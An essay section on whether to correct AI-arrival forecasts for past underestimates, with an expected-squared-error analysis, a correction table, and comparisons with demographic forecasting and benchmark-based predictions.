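### Whether to correct for past errors

A forecaster who has been too slow for several years could shift the next forecast by some fraction c of the last error. Suppose, for simplicity, that forecasts always miss by the same amount, and that the next miss will be in the same direction as the last with probability k. Taking the size of a miss as 1, the expected squared error after the correction is

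k × (1 − c)² + (1 − k) × (1 + c)²,

which is smallest when c = 2k − 1.

| Chance that the next error has the same sign | Best correction | Squared error with no correction | With the best correction | With a full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% of the last error | 1 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 1 | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 50% | None | 1 | 1 | 2 |

So a full correction helps only if errors keep their sign more than three times out of four. A partial correction helps whenever the sign is more likely to stay the same than to change, but it helps only a little unless the sign is much more likely to stay the same.

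The case for correcting forecasts rests on how well simple trend extrapolation has done. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. For most of a century, demographers who expected a slowdown were less accurate than a straight-line projection. Forecasters can act on this without estimating any bias, by checking whether their own forecast includes a slowdown and what evidence supports it. If the slowdown comes from a general feeling that the trend can't continue, they should remove it.

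However, the errors are less consistent in direction than a list of recent misses suggests. Levermore's researchers had the pace about right, and moving their dates earlier would have made the forecast worse. The people surveyed at the start of 2025 were close on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The many underestimates from 2022 to 2026 also come largely from one development, the rapid improvement of language models, which many panels failed to foresee at about the same time. Counting them as dozens of separate errors would put k far closer to 100% than the evidence supports.

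Readers also risk correcting a forecast for an error that the forecasters have already fixed. Todd had adjusted his method by the end of 2025. Lifland and colleagues have just moved their dates to 2027 because progress was faster than their model allowed. Moving those dates even earlier, on the grounds that forecasters underestimate AI, would count the same evidence twice. A correction makes more sense for a forecast that still contains the old assumption, such as a 2023 survey, than for one whose makers have already revised that assumption.

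On balance, the argument for removing an unexplained slowdown is better than the argument for adding a fixed correction. But following the trend also failed in the European data, by about a year of life expectancy per decade, though this error was smaller than the one in Japan's official forecast.

Demographers can also measure a bias directly, which AI forecasters can't do. A statistics office learns every year how far its projection was from the actual death rates, so it can estimate k from many separate errors and change its method while the projection is still in use. AI will arrive at most once, and until then forecasters have only indirect evidence, such as benchmark scores, which are weakly linked to an arrival date.

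Two results show how weak the link is between short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between how accurate people were on short-run questions and how much long-run risk they expected. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the year's events about equally well. The AI Futures Project observed that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts put the world on course for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median. But the same reasoning would also support the later dates, since the people who gave them were about as accurate. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as two forecasters who disagree about what benchmark scores mean for HLMI.

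A reader who is sure that a forecaster underestimates progress still has to decide how to correct the forecast date. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% about five years after his forecast, and models came within three points of it in little more than one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, conditional on its arriving before 2100. If the panel is making the same mistake, moving its date earlier by the three and a half to four years that Todd was off gives about 2046, while assuming that everything takes a quarter as long as the panel expects gives 2032. The benchmark record fits both corrections equally well, because it covers too few years to distinguish an error of a fixed number of years from one that grows with the length of the forecast.
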